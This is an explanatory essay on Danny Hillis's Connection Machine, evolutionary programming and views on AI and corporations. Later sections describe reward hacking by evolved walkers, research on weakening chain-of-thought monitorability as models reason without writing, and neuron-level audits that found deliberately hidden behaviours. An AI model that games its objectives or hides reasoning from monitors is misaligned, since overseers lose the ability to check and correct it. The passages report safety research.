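# Danny Hillis on Thinking Machines and AI

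## What was Danny Hillis trying to build with the Connection Machine?

W. Daniel "Danny" Hillis, born in 1956, is an American computer scientist and inventor who designed one of the first computers with tens of thousands of processors. He studied artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. In 1983 he co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation to build his design, the Connection Machine. The company failed in 1994. Hillis went on to work at Disney's theme-park design arm, then co-founded two invention firms, Applied Minds in 2000 and Applied Invention in 2015. He also co-founded the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, and designed its 10,000-year clock.

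When Hillis designed the Connection Machine, he was trying to work out why computers were so slow at things people find easy. A few terms come up throughout his work. Parallel computing means doing many parts of a calculation at the same time on many processors, instead of one after another on a single processor. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the links. A semantic network stores knowledge as points for things and labelled links for the relations between them. Emergence means that a system of many simple parts shows behaviour that no single part has. Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and those its makers or users want it to pursue, and it hardly figured in Hillis's thinking when he designed the machine.

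### The brain as evidence

Hillis's doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), starts with an early Picasso, *The Watering Place*. A person can tell at a glance that it shows a group of people and horses. A computer of the time would have had to find lines and regions among hundreds of thousands of points, work out the shapes, match them against known forms, and then use common knowledge, such as that horses have tails. Hillis estimated that this would take the fastest existing machines many days.

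Slow parts could not be the reason, because a transistor switched about a million times faster than a neuron. Hillis gave the brain roughly 10^10 neurons, each switching at most 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10^13 events a second. A large computer had about 10^9 transistors that could each switch 10^9 times a second, for a total of 10^18. On paper the computer should have beaten the brain by a factor of 100,000. (Hillis wrote 10,000, which doesn't fit his own figures.)

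He explained that this was because nearly all of the computer sat idle. The standard design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, keeps the processor separate from memory and moves data between them. The processor took up two or three percent of the silicon, and the other 97 percent was mostly idle. Building a bigger computer meant adding more memory to the same processor, so the waste grew with size. Hillis proposed to end this separation by dividing the silicon into a huge number of tiny cells, each with its own processor and a little memory.

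Many engineers thought such a machine could never work well. In *Danny Hillis interview*, Hillis told Thiel (2016), the product designer of the first Connection Machines, that he disagreed because he knew the brain worked, and the brain is many slow components running at once. In his thesis, he calls the brain an "existence proof".

The brain is good evidence for a limited conclusion, that slow parts can be enough given the right number, wiring and procedure. An engineer would still have to work out what those are, and Hillis conceded in the thesis that nobody yet fully understood the algorithms of thinking. He also underestimated how much computing power he would need. In the 2016 recording *Why I started making parallel computers*, he says he set out to make a computer thousands of times more powerful than those available, but the job turned out to need one millions of times more powerful.

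In later interviews, Hillis puts neural networks first among the machine's intended uses. He told Thiel that the machine got its name because it was meant to simulate connected networks of neurons, though he immediately added semantic networks. The opening chapter of his thesis emphasizes semantic networks instead. It gives retrieving commonsense knowledge from a semantic network as one of the main motives for the design, and mentions learning systems only in the notes at the end, as an exciting possible use. In his example, a "Color-of" link connects a point for Apple to a point for Red. If the system is told that My-Apple is an Apple, it can follow two links and infer that My-Apple is red. A realistic network would hold hundreds of thousands of concepts and millions of links, and a serial computer could take hours to answer a question like whether an apple will fall if someone drops it.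 Hillis wanted one processor for each concept, so that the processors could search the whole network in parallel.

### Amdahl's law

The standard objection to all this was Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a fraction s of a job has to run one step at a time, and that the rest divides perfectly among N processors. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5 percent of a job is serial (s = 0.05), it runs about 9 times faster with 16 processors and 19.99 times faster with 65,536. The speedup can never exceed 20, because the serial part takes the same time however many processors are added. By this reasoning, nearly all of the 65,536 processors would be wasted.

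The algebra is correct, but it rests on a weak assumption. Hillis told the podcaster Ferriss in 2024, in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*, that the law keeps the size of the problem fixed, whereas people who get a bigger computer give it a bigger problem. Suppose a job takes an hour on one processor, and three minutes of that is serial. If the parallel part becomes a thousand times larger, with a finer weather map or more documents, and the serial part stays at three minutes, one processor would need 57,003 minutes. A machine with 65,536 processors would need a little under four, a speed-up of about 14,700.

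This depends on the serial part growing much more slowly than the rest, which is true of many large problems but not all. Hillis said in the thesis that parallel processing cannot speed up every computation. He admitted to Ferriss that he couldn't have named the flaw in the proof in the 1980s. He found the proof fairly convincing at the time but went ahead because of the example of the brain.

### One instruction, 65,536 processors

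The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors, each with 4,096 bits of memory, for a total of 32 megabytes. Each processor was about as simple as a processor can be and handled one bit at a time. An ordinary computer, called the host, ran the program and broadcast each instruction to all the processors at once. Engineers call this arrangement SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data".

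Each processor held a one-bit flag, and most instructions took effect only where the flag was set, so the host could make all the odd-numbered processors add while the even-numbered ones did nothing. Sharing one set of control circuits among thousands of processors kept the hardware cheap, but it left some of them idle whenever a program branched. The machine had to run one branch while the processors on the other waited, and then run the other.

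The harder part was the wiring. A semantic network has no regular shape, so any processor might need to reach any other. Hillis used routers, small switches that pass messages along. In the simplified version in his thesis, the routers form a grid, and each message carries a label such as "2 up and 3 over". Each router moves the message one step and reduces the matching number by one, until both numbers are zero and the message has arrived. The real machine used a better layout, called a 12-dimensional hypercube. It had 4,096 chips, each with 16 processors, a router and a 12-digit binary address. Wires joined the chips whose addresses differed in exactly one digit. Each hop changed one digit, so a message could cross the machine in at most 12 hops.

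None of that mattered to the programmer. *Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) compares the network to the postal system, where anyone who knows an address can send a letter there and many letters travel at once. A programmer could change the pattern of connections by changing stored addresses. Hillis said this ability to "wire up" thousands of processors in software was the central idea, and it is why the machine has "connection" in its name.

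In his thesis, Hillis gives one speed comparison, for finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 10,000 points with about 100 links each. The algorithm labels the starting point 0, its neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until the target has a label. With a processor for every point, this takes about six steps. A plain serial version took around an hour on a VAX-11/750, a common minicomputer of the day. Hillis acknowledged that a good programmer could have improved the serial version, so the comparison somewhat overstates his design's advantage.

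### A running sum in three steps

Some calculations, such as a running sum, look inherently serial. To keep a chequebook balance, you add each entry to the total so far, so you seem to need each total before you can work out the next. Hillis and Steele described a way round this that shows how differently a programmer has to think on a parallel machine.

Eight processors each hold one number: 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6, 3. In the first step, every processor adds the value held one place to its left to its own. In the second step it adds the value two places to its left, and in the third the value four places to its left. If there is no processor that far to the left, it keeps its current value.

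| Step | Values held by the eight processors |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6, 3 |
| Add from 1 place left | 3, 4, 8, 7, 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| Add from 2 places left | 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12, 11, 14 |
| Add from 4 places left | 3, 4, 11, 11, 15, 16, 22, 25 |

The last row is the running sum. Each processor holds the total of two neighbouring values after the first step, four after the second, and eight after the third, or of all the values back to the start of the row if there are fewer. The maximum number of values in each total doubles with every step, so 65,536 values need only 16 steps.

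The method does extra work to save time. One person with a pencil needs seven additions for these eight numbers, while the parallel method makes 17. For 65,536 numbers, it makes 983,041 additions instead of 65,535. The extra work is worthwhile if the processors would otherwise be idle, but not if they have something else to do. Georgia Tech (2024) still teaches the procedure under the name "Hillis-Steele Prefix Sum", but notes that it is not work-efficient and then teaches a method that is.

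The same trick works for any operation in which the grouping doesn't matter, including finding a maximum and multiplying matrices. Hillis and Steele also used it to split the text of a computer program into words and symbols. They wrote that most of their algorithms were not new and that some of the ideas came from older programming languages such as APL.

### The rise and fall of Thinking Machines Corporation

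The project was too big for a university, so Hillis started a company while still a graduate student. William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS, and other investors put in $16 million. In 1984 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, added a $4.5 million contract. The fullest independent account is *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, by the science writer Taubes (1995).

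According to Taubes, Hillis and his co-founder, Sheryl Handler, wanted to build a tool for AI researchers. Howard Resnikov, a research director, wanted a flexible computer that could serve anybody with a large calculation to do. They argued about it in the first year, and Hillis and Handler won, which Taubes says determined much of what followed. Few AI laboratories could spend $5 million on a computer, and scientists in other fields had little use for the CM-1 because it could not run Fortran, their standard programming language, and had no special hardware for the arithmetic they needed. The company sold seven, most of them with a DARPA subsidy.

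The AI didn't succeed either. Hillis told Thiel that the company used to demonstrate a neural network that could distinguish a hammer from a pair of pliers, and that it was "pretty crude". He said the training methods were already known. The networks that finally worked, decades later, ran on hardware thousands of times faster than the biggest Connection Machine. Hillis had some success using the machines to evolve programs by random variation and selection, which became his preferred route to a thinking machine.

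Meanwhile the company drifted towards scientific computing. The CM-2 of 1987 could run Fortran and added conventional arithmetic chips. The head of the company's AI group told Taubes that many of the first customers did most of their computing on those chips and ignored the 64,000 small processors. Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989 and led the market for parallel supercomputers in 1990, with sales of about $65 million. In 1995, in *Close to the Singularity*, Hillis called it an irony that scientific computing had distracted the company from the thinking computer he had set out to make.

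The last model, the CM-5, came out in 1991 and gave up most of the original design. It used far fewer processors, and each was an ordinary microprocessor that could follow its own instructions. Taubes reports that when the company announced the CM-5, it was slower than the CM-2, partly because the chips it needed weren't ready. A CM-5 topped the world ranking of supercomputers in 1993, but by then the company was short of money. It had lost $17 million in 1992, and in August 1994 it filed for bankruptcy protection.

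Hillis and Taubes explain this differently. In Web of Stories' *No future for Thinking Machines*, recorded in 2016, Hillis says he wanted to sell the company to IBM but Handler refused. He also blames Cray, the leading supercomputer maker, for political manoeuvres that made his machines illegal to export and steered government buyers towards computers compatible with their existing ones, which were Cray's. He calls it a Pyrrhic victory for Cray because the company went bankrupt a few years later.

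Taubes supports part of this account. He too says that Handler blocked every deal around 1990, when the company could have found a rich partner. When IBM and Sun Microsystems looked at the company again later, its debts, including $36 million in future rent, put them off. Export rules did tighten in those years. But the two accounts nearly contradict each other on government purchases, because Taubes says the government had been favouring Thinking Machines. DARPA had subsidised the sale of some 24 Connection Machines, a gift equal to a fifth of everything the company had ever earned. When the *Wall Street Journal* exposed this in 1991, the other manufacturers were furious and the subsidies stopped. The company then had to compete in an open market with a late product, while paying about $37 a square foot for offices when a neighbour paid $8.

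Hillis is also mistaken about Cray, or at least compresses the story. *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11* (1995) reports that Cray Computer sought bankruptcy protection in March 1995. The main rival of Thinking Machines was Cray Research, a separate, established company that had been the profitable firm in the business.

Taubes's account of the causes is more convincing because it explains why losing government favour was fatal to the company. Hillis's account doesn't really conflict with it when read alongside his other remarks. Hillis told Thiel that he was a bad businessman who made a lot of stupid mistakes, and he has said more than once that he wanted the machine but never much wanted the company. In MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), he says that supercomputing turned out to be "a technology, not a business". The hardware side went to Sun and the software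 eventually went to Oracle.

### What descends from it

Hillis counts graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models now train, among the Connection Machine's descendants. He described them to Thiel as "basically little Connection Machines". Both apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, but so did several earlier computers. Hillis and Steele list the ILLIAC IV, the Goodyear MPP and the ICL DAP as machines of the same general kind, and the ILLIAC IV was running, with 64 processors, in the 1970s. They wrote that the Connection Machine differed from these because any processor could send a message to any other, and because programs could treat the number of processors as adjustable. Hillis concedes in the Thiel interview that graphics chips don't have so much of "the connection part", so they resemble his machine mainly in features it shared with earlier computers.

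He has also suggested a more direct link, telling Ferriss that someone at one of his chip suppliers took very similar chips, made them for video games, and built the company that became Nvidia. If so, a person connects the two companies, but the story doesn't show that Nvidia's designs owed anything to his. "Forerunner" is therefore a fairer word for the Connection Machine here than "ancestor", which claims too much. Hillis himself told MIT Technology Review in 2006 that he was just one of many people who developed massively parallel computing.

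The second claim concerns MapReduce, the method Google made famous for processing huge amounts of data on many computers. Its "map" step applies the same function to every piece of data, and its "reduce" step combines the results, for instance by adding them up. Hillis told Thiel that this was his programming model, built into the hardware, and that it was "no coincidence" that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been an early Connection Machine programmer. His description of the model holds up, since the language he designed for the machine had one notation for mapping and another for reduction. But he built it on Lisp, a much older language, and wrote in his thesis that its control structure was very similar to those of APL and FP. APL already had reduction as a basic operation. Google's engineers could have drawn on these older languages without ever seeing a Connection Machine. Brin's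 experience makes an influence plausible, but it is the only evidence Hillis offers.

The link to Google's Knowledge Graph is much firmer, because Google bought Metaweb, which Hillis and colleagues had founded in 2005 to build a large semantic network of general knowledge, open to anyone. Metaweb's technology became the basis of the Knowledge Graph, the store of facts that Google consults when it answers a search. Hillis told Thiel that Metaweb was a way of redoing the old project once parallel computers had arrived. By 2016, he said, the Knowledge Graph covered hundreds of billions of entities, and Google ran each search twice, once on keywords and once on meanings. Metaweb's chief technology officer, John Giannandrea, had by then become Google's head of search.

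## Can people build a thinking machine they do not understand?

By the late 1980s Hillis had a computer with 65,536 processors, but he had no theory of intelligence to implement on it. In his 1988 essay *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, he considers whether someone building an AI needs such a theory.

### Apes and songs

Hillis's first examples are snowflakes and whirlpools. Both have elaborate structure, yet they come from water molecules that follow a few simple rules, and no molecule contains a plan of the whole. If intelligence emerged from neurons in the same way, an engineer could wire up enough artificial neurons and wait for them to start thinking. The idea appeals to AI builders because it would let them skip the hardest part of the job, working out what intelligence is. But Hillis saw that calling a behaviour emergent doesn't tell anyone how to connect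 the parts or why the result should think.

So he added a fable about how human intelligence might have emerged, which he retold to Ferriss in 2024. Some apes grunt and copy each other's grunts. The sounds mean nothing at first, but they convey the ape's mood. Social animals gain from noticing moods, so over many generations the apes' brains get better at telling sounds apart. These grunted songs evolve as well. Apes repeat a catchy song more than a dull one, and a song that helps its singers spreads further because it ends up with more singers. Eventually the songs become human culture and ideas, and the apes become able to hold ideas and pass them on. In the fable, a human mind is a partnership between the ape and the ideas.

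The biology may well be wrong, but Hillis's conclusion about machines depends only on a weaker claim, that people get much of their intelligence from other people. In *Close to the Singularity*, he says that a human brought up without other humans "isn't a very smart machine at all". An AI builder would then have to make a machine that can hold human ideas and put the ideas in. Hillis told Ferriss he had predicted that people would build powerful enough machines and then "infect" them with human culture, but he hadn't known where the culture would come from.

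The companies that build large language models train them on an enormous amount of human writing from the internet, which is very close to what the fable calls for. Hillis describes the result as human intelligence on an artificial substrate. This is the most impressive of his early predictions, though he was less specific about how the machine would be taught. In 1995 he expected a thinking machine to become smart by interacting with people and being part of their culture, but a language model absorbs most of its culture from text before it talks to anyone.

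Hillis also told Ferriss that it may be easier to make intelligence than to understand it, and that people may never understand it. The writer Kevin Kelly, who joined the interview, compared the present to the 1700s, when the cleverest people had hopelessly wrong ideas about electricity. Hillis thought the comparison was fair, except for the "never". It supports only the first half of his view, because people used electricity before they had a good theory of it but later found one.

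### The case against boxes

In the 1980s Hillis still thought he could engineer each piece of intelligence separately. By 1995 he had decided this was possible in principle but would take three hundred years.

Engineers cope with a complicated machine by dividing it into modules. Each team builds one, and the teams agree in advance on how the modules will connect. Hillis imagined Marvin Minsky ordering modules for vision, grammar and reasoning, and giving the vision module to the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio. Poggio would need modules for colour and depth. The depth team would need one module to judge distance from focus and another to judge it from the difference between two eyes' views. The project would end up with tens of thousands of people making modules.

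Hillis objected that the complexity would overwhelm the people managing it, as he had learned from building Connection Machines, and that a brain probably doesn't divide up so neatly. Biological systems are roughly hierarchical, but their parts also interact in many ways that cut across the hierarchy, and a design with fixed connections between boxes leaves those interactions out. He didn't think the brain was magical, and wrote that it does nothing that any universal information-processing device couldn't do.

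The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a thinking machine might divide neatly into parts even if a brain doesn't. The figure of three hundred years is a guess with no calculation behind it. Still, the history of AI tends to support the argument. Researchers spent decades building modules for vision and grammar by hand, and large trained networks later outperformed those modules in both areas.

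Hillis's alternative was simulated evolution. He would have the computer make a hundred million random sequences of instructions, run them all, keep the 10 percent that came closest to what he wanted, and produce the next generation by swapping pieces between the survivors and adding mutations. He said he had bred a program for alphabetizing words that was much more efficient than anything he could have written, but he couldn't explain how it worked.

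### Breeding a sorter

The published experiment is more modest and more interesting. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, set out to breed sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each one looks at the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough for four numbers:

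| Positions compared | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The same five comparisons sort any four numbers. Hillis wanted the shortest list of comparisons that would sort any 16, a problem with what he called a long history of surprises. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a method that needed 65 comparisons, and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later others got it down to 63. In 1969 Shapiro found a list of 62, and later that year Green found one of 60.

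Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The computer scored each network by the share of test cases it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred. Each network had a place on a grid and mated with near neighbours. Most of the best networks known begin with the same 32 comparisons. Hillis gave these to the whole population at the start, so evolution mainly had to find the other thirty or so.

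The best network it found had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. Hillis saw two reasons. A decent network would spread until it dominated its part of the grid, and then almost any change to it made it worse, so progress stopped. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the scores no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones.

He fixed both problems by letting the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. It lived at the same grid point as a network and scored one point for each case the network got wrong. If a flawed design spread, parasites that exploited the flaw scored more often and spread too. As a result, populations with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands of generations, whereas those with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred. Each network also needed far fewer tests,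 because the surviving tests were hard.

With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons. That was better than Bose and Nelson's network, Batcher's 63 and Shapiro's 62, but not Green's 60, which was still the record in the mid-2020s, though nobody had proved it was the minimum. So blind variation and selection, with a head start of 32 comparisons, came within one comparison of the best that people have managed. This is a good result, but only for one small, sharply defined puzzle. The sorters also had no culture to learn from, nothing like the songs, and that matters for how far anyone could have extended the method towards building a mind.

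### The pilot and the walkers

Hillis expected people to object to trusting a program that nobody understands to fly an aeroplane. He replied that passengers already trust such a program, because a human pilot is the product of a very similar process. He said he had much less confidence in the plane, which clever engineers had designed in detail.

Hillis said he knew that the evolved sorter worked because he had tested it. But sorting networks are unusually easy to test. A network that correctly sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers, so trying every sequence amounts to a proof. An evolved autopilot can't be tested this way, because nobody can try every situation that a plane might meet. Passengers trust human pilots partly because pilots resemble them. A pilot wants to get home, can answer questions, and tends to fail in ways that other people have seen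 before. An evolved autopilot might have none of these traits.

The best counterexample comes from Hillis's own 2016 essay, which the Long Now Foundation later republished. He mentions simulated walking machines that evolved on the Connection Machine and took advantage of an obscure rounding error in its arithmetic hardware, unknown to the programmers. Selection rewarded walking in the simulation, so designs that used the error survived. Hillis counts this among the surprises and delights of the method, and thinks artefacts of this kind may have some of the robustness of living things. This example looks more like fragility, because a gait that depends on a rounding error could fail on a computer without the error, and testing on the original machine would not reveal the problem.

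AI researchers now call this reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It's one of the main practical difficulties in alignment. Hillis's parasites are a partial remedy because they search for failures the programmer didn't think of, but they can only search within the simulation.

### Training instead of breeding

A large neural network fits Hillis's general description well. Its makers specify what they want and use a search to find the procedure. They search with a method called gradient descent instead of breeding, and this difference explains a good deal about why the networks succeeded.

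Simulated evolution changes a candidate at random and then finds out whether the change helped. Each candidate gets a single score, which contains no hint about which of its parts to alter. Gradient descent calculates the hint. The computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and uses calculus to work out how a small change in each connection strength, or weight, would affect that error. Then it changes every weight at once:

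new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. One round gives a network with a billion weights a billion of these corrections, whereas a bred candidate would get only one number. But gradient descent requires the error to change smoothly as the weights change. A comparison between positions 3 and 7 can't move one percent of the way towards positions 3 and 8, so breeding was a sensible choice for sorting networks. Hillis knew about gradient descent, and his 1990 paper lists it among methods with a very similar goal, since they all use information about some solutions to choose which to try next.

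The other difference is the data. A computer can check whether 16 numbers are in order, so the sorters needed no human examples. Nobody can write such a check for good conversation, so developers start by training a language model to predict the next piece of human text, billions of times, and the text serves as the specification. Later they add reinforcement learning, which looks more like Hillis's scheme. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Even then, gradient descent usually makes the changes, and the model starts with what it learned from human writing, whereas the alphabetising programs started as random instructions.

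Hillis was right that people would produce capable machines by searching for them, and that this would take much less than three hundred years. But he backed the wrong kind of search in 1995, and the kind that worked depended on the culture he had asked for in 1988.

### One little box of intelligence

By December 2024 Hillis was distinguishing AI from "what's called AI right now". He told Ferriss that early AI researchers always included in their diagrams a box for a neural network that recognised patterns and guessed the obvious next thing, and that they assumed it would be the easy part. It turned out to need a far bigger network and far more data than anyone had expected, but now somebody had built it, and this "little box of intelligence" was what people meant by AI. He said it was very good at imitation, and compared it to his granddaughter, who could chat with an electrician using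 phrases she had heard, with no idea what electricity was. The rest of intelligence, he said, would have to wait until people had other ideas.

Less than two years later, this description of AI is hard to defend. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and that OpenAI released its own later the same day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with more terms. The determinant of a large grid can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that calculating the permanent with additions and multiplications takes a number of operations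 that must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size n. Anthropic's lower bound on that number is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least some constant times". Since n^k equals exp(k log n), the bound eventually exceeds n^k for every k.

The proof-checking program Lean has verified versions of both proofs. The models had no proof of VP ≠ VNP to imitate. They used old techniques, as human mathematicians do, including diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) takes the joke in its title from "stochastic parrots", a 2021 term for language models. Hillis's granddaughter story rather resembles that term.

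Hillis had partly allowed for this. He said that AI would be in a different place within a year, that it was just starting to get beyond imitation, and that people were underestimating what it would do in the long run. But his picture of the neural network as one box that needs others has aged badly. The systems that found these proofs are still large neural networks, with more training and better ways of using them. Developers did need new ideas, but most of those ideas made neural networks do more. The picture also fits poorly with his own argument of 1995, when he had good reasons to doubt that a mind comes in separate boxes.

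His phrase about human intelligence on an artificial substrate is also somewhat harder to defend now. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and described the mathematical code at its centre as "alien craziness". Bad writing explains some of this, but it is still odd to find in a product of human culture.

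The unique games proof has a Lean certificate, so mathematicians can rely on the result before they understand it, much as Hillis could rely on a sorter that had passed all 65,536 tests. Nobody can get that kind of guarantee for most of what AI systems do, so people have to look at the system itself.

### Reading the parts, watching the whole

Hillis took his strongest position on this in the 2016 essay. He wrote that it may be difficult to tell the purpose of a particular line in an evolved program, and that the very idea that it has one is probably confused. Engineers give parts their purposes, but a simulated biological process finds what works without understanding it or giving any part a purpose. If that's right, the same might be true of trained neural networks, since no engineer chose their weights.

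Until recently many researchers who study the insides of AI models thought something similar about individual neurons, the simple units of a network. One famous neuron in an image model responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts share one. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. He estimates that when positive and negative responses are counted separately, roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts turn out to respond to a single idea that has broadened. One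 neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, so this is a large change. He calls the claim a working hypothesis and says the 90 percent depends on what you count as one job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. An AI judge given short descriptions of neurons in a related model could tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

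That second result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23. Within each of four families of models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same 2.9 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text as the smallest. Anyone following a single step of a larger model therefore has more neurons to read about, even if every neuron has a clear label.

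Hillis seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people can understand a machine's parts, at least for networks trained by gradient descent. Evolved programs may be messier. But people who can read all the parts may still not understand the whole system. Hillis could read every instruction in the alphabetising program he evolved, yet he couldn't say how the program worked.

Evidence about whole systems is less encouraging. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well this catches bad behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything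 down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

Researchers at OpenAI expect this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes. They admit that these are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Still, both trends could make it harder to supervise a machine by reading its notes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as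 intended.

If a model's written reasoning becomes less useful, people may have to rely more on examining its neurons to understand it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Looking at neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. It also suggested that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it. Using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

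## Why does Hillis call corporations and states the first machine intelligences?

Hillis thinks corporations and governments are the first artificial intelligences, and that their goals already differ from those of the people who built them. People were building them long before anyone trained a large neural network, and could neither fully understand nor control them. Hillis developed the argument in three texts for the literary agent John Brockman, who runs the online salon Edge and edits books of essays by its members.

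### From comparison to theory

The earliest source is *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015), a one-page answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. In it, Hillis describes governments, corporations and charities as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions". People designed them to serve the common good, but did so imperfectly, and the organisations developed goals of their own. He wrote that no intelligent chief executive believes their company efficiently maximises the benefit to its shareholders, but that without such organisations nobody could feed seven billion people. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so". They would be powerful enough to hurt people and wouldn't always act in people's interests, but they might still help over the long term.

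In 2015 Hillis treated organisations mainly as a precedent for AI, but by 2019 he was saying that they were AI. His chapter *The First Machine Intelligences*, in Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019), begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener called armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". Hillis adds that even in Wiener's day they also needed telephones, telegraphs and tabulating machines, and that now they need networks of computers. He calls these organisations hybrid superintelligences, meaning large organisations of people and information technology that can know and do more than any individual.

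Hillis counts these organisations as intelligences because they perceive, decide and act. He says people are speaking literally when they talk about what China wants or what General Motors is trying to do. An organisation's goals may be muddled and contradictory, as a person's often are, but they direct what it does. Some of these goals exist in its policies, incentives and habits rather than in anybody's head. He imagines an oil company full of people who care about the environment, whose incentive schemes still lead it to cut corners on environmental safety. He also recalls complimenting the chief executive of a large corporation on its contribution to a humanitarian relief effort. The executive replied, without irony, that the company had decided to do more of that to make its brand more likeable.

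Hillis calls these aims emergent goals, because nobody set them. The oil company doesn't quite fit, since somebody wrote the incentive scheme and the shareholders do want the earnings. Facebook, an example he used later in 2019, doesn't quite fit either. He said nobody there had decided to help conspiracy theorists find each other, and that this emerged from the business model. But that is a side effect, which a company can have without having goals.

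The political scientist Robert Axelrod offered a better example at the same meeting. A small restaurant aims to make money and survive. It won't try to control how the government regulates restaurants, but a huge chain can, so large companies tend to acquire the further goal of controlling their surroundings. Hillis also made a stronger claim, that organisations often treat their own leaders' and shareholders' attempts to influence them as noise. A researcher could use this claim to tell a real goal from a side effect, by looking for companies that keep working around their leaders' reforms. Hillis didn't give a documented case.

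### Machines as the brains of organisations

That meeting produced the fullest version of the argument, a talk and discussion that Edge published in September 2019. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) places organisations in a long series. Chemicals organised themselves into life, cells into animals, and people into societies. At each level, he says, the system eventually moved its information processing into a separate part (DNA, then neurons, then writing and computers), and most of the interesting developments then happened there. He thinks people overlook the next level because they expect AI to look like a golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend.

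In Hillis's argument, information technology holds the organisation together. Large companies used to fill skyscrapers with people who did nothing but telephone other people in the company. An employee could also quietly ignore a policy that was stupid or unkind. Software makes this harder because the policy is built in, so the person at the desk may be unable to help even if they want to.

AI extends the same process. Hillis noted that most large-scale AI served corporations, and that states were catching up. He told the meeting to think of runaway AIs as the "artificial brains" of organisations that already had goals of their own. Better technology would bring these organisations more money, which would buy more technology. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson shares part of this view. In *Living with AGI* (2018), she argues that the real effect of AI is to change what governments, corporations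 and neighbourhoods can do, and that the media have concentrated on the wrong threat, a machine with motives of its own.

Hillis concluded that people should stop designing laws of robotics for hypothetical machines and design some for corporations. He thought this "ought to be an easier job", and that anyone who managed it could apply the lessons straight away.

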